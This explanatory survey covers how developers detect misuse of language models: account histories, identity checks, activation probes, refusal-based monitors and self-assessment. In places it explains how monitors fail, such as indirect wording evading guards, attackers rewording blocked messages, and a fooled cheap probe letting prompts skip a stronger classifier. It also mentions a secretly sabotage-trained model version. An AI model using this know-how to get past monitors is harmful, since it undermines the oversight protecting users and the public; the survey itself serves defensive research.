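A user's earlier conversations can provide evidence that the current one lacks, and a detector that assesses each conversation separately discards it. Suppose a malicious user is twice as likely as an honest one to send each of a series of messages, and the messages are independent given the type of user. One message raises a prior chance of malice of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500. Ten messages multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the same prior to about 51%.

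Even malicious users send mostly harmless prompts, so averaging over a long history hides the harmful ones. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a buffer that keeps only each user's most suspicious prompts, which a model then judges together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the area under the curve rose from 0.71 to 0.86 compared with judging prompts separately. With a fine-tuned Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the buffer is used to judge whether a user is harmful, while a prompt filter judges individual prompts.

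Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose tracking what a user has obtained instead of what the user claims to want. They argue that stated intent is a weak signal because anyone can add "for a class project" to a request, whereas outputs are harder to disguise.

Isak and Dressman's system keeps an expert-written checklist of components for each type of harm. After each session it marks the components the model produced, and the marks are permanent. If a type of harm has four components and a user obtained one in March and another in June, the record shows two of four. The system flags the user once the share of marked components passes a threshold. Harmless sessions add no marks, so they cannot lower that share. In Isak and Dressman's experiments, a rival method that compressed each user's history became less accurate when harmless sessions or repeated requests filled the history.

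Permanent marks could also produce false alarms. Over several years, a web developer may legitimately create login pages, bulk emails and scripts, which are also components of a phishing kit. The longer an honest person uses the service, the more of these components the system will mark. Letting marks expire would reduce this problem, but it would also help a patient attacker.

The method assumes that each person uses one account. Isak and Dressman leave the problem of people who use several accounts to future work. They suggest tracking IP addresses, but this would group together people who share a connection.

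### Verified roles

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking who users are before a model answers dual-use questions. In the paper's example, either a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack could ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Experts would divide each field into categories by risk. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge might be open to everyone, gene-editing protocols might require proof of identity, and viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate.

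*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that users who want a model's dual-use capabilities could submit a statement of intended use for review, as some universities require for dual-use research. It also suggests identity checks like those banks perform on customers. OpenAI has a similar programme that gives trusted security workers freer access.

Wybitul estimates that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user, paid once, and that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Wybitul did not test how much misuse the system would prevent. Measuring this would require knowing how many malicious users pass each check.

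Operators could apply the checks only to requests the model now refuses. Honest users would then lose nothing, because they could accept the refusal as before or verify themselves. Extending the checks to questions the model now answers would make misuse harder, but some honest users would face a new obstacle.

**False claims.** People can lie about their role, borrow a colleague's account or misuse a genuine certificate. Wybitul replies that external checks are much harder to fake than a sentence in a chat. Imperfect checks can still be useful, but their value falls quickly as more malicious users pass them. In the earlier example of 100 identical requests, verification added 0.145 bits when 10% of malicious users were verified. It would add about 0.05 bits if 40% were, and nothing if they passed as often as honest users. Proof of identity alone is also weak evidence of intent. It is mainly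 useful for deterring misuse and helping investigators after an incident.

Linking real names to sensitive questions creates a privacy risk, because a government could demand the record or a thief could steal it. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which analyses usage while protecting privacy. These measures address only part of the risk, because investigators can trace an incident to a person only if somebody keeps a record linking the two. An operator could reduce the exposure by having an outside service confirm that a user holds a certificate without passing on the user's name, but this would make incidents harder to trace. Account histories raise the same problem even without names. A checklist like Isak and Dressman's reveals less than stored conversations do, although a reviewer would probably need the conversations to tell a phishing kit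 from a web developer's work.

**Unequal treatment.** Some countries do not issue the certificates a system might require, and students, independent researchers and people without identity papers may have no way to qualify. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and offering manual approval to people who face these barriers. Manual review costs more than an automated check, and reviewers can be biased or deceived. An operator can also exclude fewer honest users by requiring certificates only for the most dangerous material, and by treating a missing certificate as missing evidence, not a sign of bad intent. In the example of 100 requests, 18 of the 27 unverified users were honest.

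## What a model's internal states and self-assessment add

As a language model processes a message, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Detectors that use these activations sometimes outperform detectors that use the text. This is puzzling because the activations depend only on the text and the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training and are the same for every message.

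### What activations can reveal

Identical messages produce the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so if two people type the same words, the activations cannot show which of them means harm.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general result for facts that a conversation settles, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. Let X be the conversation so far, A an activation, and Z an explanation in English that another model writes after reading A. If X determines the fact Y, and the weights are independent of the conversation, then:

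I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;A) ≤ I(Y;X) = H(Y)

The equality holds because the conversation leaves no uncertainty about Y. Both inequalities follow from the data processing inequality, since the explanation depends on Y only through the activation, and the activation depends on Y only through the conversation.

The theorem does not cover harm labels that remain uncertain once the text is known. For those labels, the earlier limit on text-only detectors also applies to detectors that read the model's activations, provided that its weights are unrelated to who is sending the message.

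Activations can add information about the model itself. Suppose a company runs two versions of a model in equal numbers, and someone has secretly trained one of them to write sabotaged code. A user's prompt gives 0 bits of information about which version received it. The activations could give the full 1 bit, because the two versions process the prompt differently. But someone who had the weights could compute the activations from the prompt, so seeing them would add no information.

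Denamganaï tested both kinds of fact on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For facts about the conversation, a judge model had to pick the one true description of a conversation out of nine. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched a judge given mismatched evidence and 100% was perfect. Judges that read the conversation scored 92% to 100%, while those that read an explanation of one activation scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The other test asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint. A simple classifier could detect the hint's effect from the activations, but the written explanations never mentioned the hint.

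Whether a request is harmful does not depend on the model processing it, so the model's activations can improve detection only by increasing usable information or reducing the compute needed. A large model's activations already encode much of a message's meaning, which a tiny classifier can use.

### How a probe works

Like Llorente-Saguer's detector, an activation probe is usually a weighted sum of activations, with weights learned from labelled prompts. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes several versions built at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The simplest averages each activation over the prompt's tokens, whereas Llorente-Saguer took the highest value.

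As with average surprisal, a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also score each token separately and keep a running average:

average after token t = 0.5 × score of token t + 0.5 × average after token t − 1

The prompt's score is the highest value the running average reaches. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and all score 0.1 except two neighbouring ones in the middle that score 0.9. The ordinary average is about 0.12, but the running average peaks at 0.7.

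A third version appends a question asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then reads the activations at the last token. The question encourages the model to gather the relevant evidence in one place, but processing it takes extra computation.

### Performance and cost

Cunningham and colleagues trained their detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that people had written to break through other safeguards. The baselines were separate classifiers of several sizes from the same model family, trained on the same data. The table gives extra computation as a share of what the main model uses. The computation figures for the retrained layer and the two probes without an added question are illustrative, because the real ones depend on confidential details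 of the model.

| Detector | Extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on average activations | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with running average | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe with added question | 3% | Similar to the running average |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | Slightly above a classifier costing 25% |

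The retrained layer matched a classifier that used about six times as much compute, even though the text was the only source of information for both. This shows how much a detector can gain by reusing the main model's computation.

A probe can also select which prompts a stronger classifier checks. Suppose the classifier is as large as the main model, and the probe uses 0.1% as much compute and passes on 5% of harmless prompts. Together they use 5.1% of the compute needed to run the classifier on every prompt. In the tests, two-stage systems used less than a tenth of the compute with little loss of accuracy. Some were slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, probably because the two detectors raised false alarms on different prompts.

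None of these detectors was tested against attackers trying to defeat it. The people who wrote the attack prompts had targeted other models and didn't know about the probes. In a two-stage system, if an attacker finds wording that the probe classifies as safe, the prompt never reaches the stronger classifier.

*LLM Safety From Within* compares a more elaborate probe, SIREN, with guard models built from the same language models. SIREN trains a probe on each layer and keeps only the activations with the largest weights. It then combines these across layers, giving more weight to layers whose probes did well, and trains a small neural network on the result. For a model with 4 billion parameters, this network has about 14 million.

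| Underlying model | SIREN, average F1 | Guard model, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 77.0% |

The comparison favours SIREN, because its training data came from the same seven benchmarks as the test data, while the guards ran as released. SIREN could therefore learn each benchmark's definition of harm. More than half of its 3.3-point lead over the larger Qwen guard came from a single benchmark, and the guard did better on two of the other six.

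A more informative test used a benchmark of models' written reasoning that SIREN had not trained on. SIREN beat the 8-billion-parameter guard there by an average of 11.2 points of F1. However, *LLM Safety From Within* does not compare SIREN with a text classifier trained on the same examples, so its results can't separate the benefit of reading activations from that of the training data.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same subject

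Schwarz tested whether a probe that separates obviously harmful requests from ordinary ones can also separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same subject. Language models wrote 450 pairs of requests, and Schwarz reviewed each pair by hand. The two requests in a pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but only one was harmful.

The probes used the difference between average activations for 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca instructions, much like the simpler version of Llorente-Saguer's detector. On similar data, their AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 across five models. On the main test set of 70 pairs, it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With the original thresholds, the probes caught 94.3% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless ones. The same thresholds had flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, many of which contain alarming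 words.

The probes usually scored the harmful request in a pair higher than the harmless one, but no single threshold separated the two in every pair. For example, suppose a probe gives the harmful request 0.9 and the harmless one 0.8 in a pair about malware, but 0.6 and 0.5 in a pair about fraud. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request.

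Schwarz then chose new thresholds using some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the others. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 22.9% to 32.9%. Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same activations from the original prompts, made the opposite mistake at their transferred thresholds, catching only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful requests while flagging at most 21.4% of the harmless ones.

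The results were much better when the probes were trained on matched pairs. On pairs held out from training, their AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995 for the three models tested, and the average error was 3.6% to 11.4%. Probes trained on the 70 pairs had AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two larger sets. The activations already contained the distinction, but the probes had not learned to use it from the original training examples.

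The text contained most of this distinction too. A classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.955 when trained on matched pairs, compared with 0.535 when trained on the original prompts. Schwarz also tested whether adding activations to text-based features improved predictions. The measured change was slightly negative for all three models and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

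These pairs probably make the task easier than it is in practice. Language models wrote both requests in each pair, so differences in style may have revealed some labels. When another model checked the pairs, it agreed in only 72.1% of cases that the two requests had similar phrasing. Schwarz also labelled each request by the action it asked for, so the test did not include identical requests from people with different intentions.

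### Requests that the model answers

A monitor adds little when it catches a request the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measured detection separately for requests a model refused and requests it answered.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Karne gave each version to the language model Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted it as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. For 297 of the 344 requests that the model answered only in softer form, two automated graders both judged at least one reply harmful.

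The monitors' thresholds allowed them to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table shows how many of the indirect requests each monitor caught.

| Monitor | Input | Caught, model refused | Caught, model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
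| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% |

The three monitors that read activations caught the most refused requests, but on answered requests they did worse than every text guard except Llama Guard 3. A test that combined refused and answered requests would make these monitors look more useful than they are. Adding more monitors didn't help much either. Karne limited each combination to 1% false positives and found that no pair of monitors did better than the best single monitor when a flag from either one counted.

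The monitors and the model they protect both seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne found that the model's activations resembled those of harmful prompts less as the wording softened. Karne then added the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect versions of requests to Qwen3Guard's activations, without changing the text. This raised the share of answered indirect requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. Using the difference between blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so bluntness alone could change the verdict.

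Training the text guard on more varied wording removed most of this weakness. The table gives results for Qwen3Guard on requests held out from training, again with thresholds set for 1% false positives on WildChat.

| Training examples added | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
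| Harmful requests at three levels of bluntness | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

When the training examples at three levels were all harmful, the guard learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless examples at the same three levels corrected this. Further training on harmless requests that contain alarming words, with a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text, cut its false positive rate on XSTest to 4.8%.

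The improved guard still took only text as input, so its earlier misses on these requests were not evidence that text alone is insufficient to detect them. But the harmless examples were rewritten everyday prompts, mostly on other subjects. Vague requests on sensitive subjects may be harder to classify, because a curious person and a criminal are more likely to phrase them the same way.

### Comparing probes with refusals

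A model's refusals can be used to detect harmful requests without extra computation. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared probes with refusals at equal false-positive rates in 15 models. For each model, they set every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

The wording of the 2,248 test prompts disguised whether they were harmful. Some were harmful requests with a persuasive justification, and others were harmless requests with violent-sounding words. The models typically refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. The table gives the median share of harmful prompts caught. The probes and the classifiers that used a text encoder learned from 2,000 examples of each class, while this version of Latent Guard used 100.

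| Detector | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard | Activations at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe | Activations at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Neural-network probe | Activations at the end of the request | 36.0% |
| Linear classifier | Text encoder | 32.7% |
| Neural-network classifier | Text encoder | 34.9% |
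| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard | Activations just before the reply | 43.9% |

At the end of the request, probes did about as well as similar classifiers using an ordinary text encoder, as one would expect if both were extracting the same information from the text. The probes had a clear advantage only on harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where the linear probe's AUROC was about 0.11 higher than the linear text classifier's, and was higher in all 15 models.

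Activations just before the reply gave the best result, but by then the model's decision whether to refuse is largely settled. To test whether the scores reflected harm or this decision, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. Scores that measured only how harmful a prompt looked could not consistently match both models' opposite decisions. On a scale where 0 means no link to each model's own decision, Latent Guard scored 0.42 when applied just before the reply, and the probability that a model would begin its reply with a refusal scored 0.49. All 19 detectors that read the end of the request scored between 0.05 and 0.15.

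A detector that follows the model's decision can catch requests that the model nearly refused, but not those it had no tendency to refuse. Some of the measured gain also arose because the study identified refusals by looking for stock phrases such as apologies. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that lacked these phrases, only 13 contained harmful help when Mishra and colleagues had them checked. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals in different words, so a monitor that flagged those prompts often matched what the model had done.

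These results do not rule out using probes as a first check that takes little compute. Karne notes that developers already use them in production, citing work on Google's Gemini and on Anthropic's classifiers. But a developer who wants a probe to catch the model's mistakes needs to test it on requests that the model answers.

### Self-assessment

Self-assessment asks the model for a verdict in words. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic does this with Claude. After each reply, the system adds a short hidden instruction to consider whether the conversation is safe. Claude then records:

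- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence reason

The model still has its intermediate results from the conversation in memory, so it needs to read only the new instruction and write a few tokens. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the extra computation at under 2%.

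Unlike a prompt filter, self-assessment takes the reply into account. It adds no information to the conversation, but a more capable model can use more of the information already there. According to 凤凰网, at a 1% false-positive rate the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. The models also caught most fraud cases when the developers had left fraud out of the training examples.

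At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones, so most of the conversations it missed were lower priority. The stronger classifier was a language model instructed to judge conversations.

Self-assessment seems better suited to finding abusive accounts than to blocking individual messages. 凤凰网 reports that using it to block attacks in real time would only cut their success rate from 79% to 54%, because attackers can see which messages are blocked and try other wording. Anthropic instead runs it in the background and groups the flags by customer each day. Zhang and colleagues write that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

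Grouping flags by account helps because false alarms rarely build up on one account. Suppose reviewers examine any account with at least three flags in ten conversations. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of a flag, an honest user reaches three flags in about one of every 9,000 sets of ten conversations. A user whose ten conversations each have a 78% chance of a flag almost always reaches three. But an honest security researcher may have similar conversations every day, so false alarms on that account are not independent and can build up quickly.

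### Agreement with a classifier and accuracy on harm

The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, and that classifier can be wrong. In an invented example, 120 of 10,000 conversations are harmful. The stronger classifier flags 100 conversations, 80 of them harmful, and misses the other 40 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 78 of the classifier's 100. It also flags 1% of the remaining 9,900, or 99 conversations, which count as false positives because the classifier did not flag them.

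| Group of conversations | Total | Truly harmful | Flagged by self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 100 | 80 | 78 |
| Not flagged by the classifier | 9,900 | 40 | 99 |

Given these numbers, self-assessment could catch anywhere from 48% to 98% of the 120 harmful conversations, and anywhere from 33% to 67% of its flags could be correct. In the worst case, the 78 flags it shares with the classifier include all 20 of the classifier's false alarms, and its other 99 flags are all on harmless conversations, so it would catch only 58 harmful ones. In the best case, all 78 shared flags are correct and the other 99 include all 40 harmful conversations that the classifier missed, so it would catch 118.

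Training can raise a model's agreement with a classifier without making its self-assessment more accurate. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned self-assessment partly from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and was then rewarded for matching that model's priority ratings. If the classifier used in the test makes mistakes similar to Mythos Preview's, copying those mistakes raises the agreement score. Two detectors can also agree because the text gives both of them too little information. For example, if both pass every request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", they agree on all of those requests but miss the ones sent by criminals.

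To estimate how accurately the systems detect actual harm, reviewers would need to check a random sample of the conversations that neither system flagged, and samples of those that one or both flagged. This takes many reviews when harm is rare. If 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged conversations were harmful, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three harmful ones. To measure how often the systems miss harmful intent, reviewers would also need evidence from outside the text, such as the results of later investigations.
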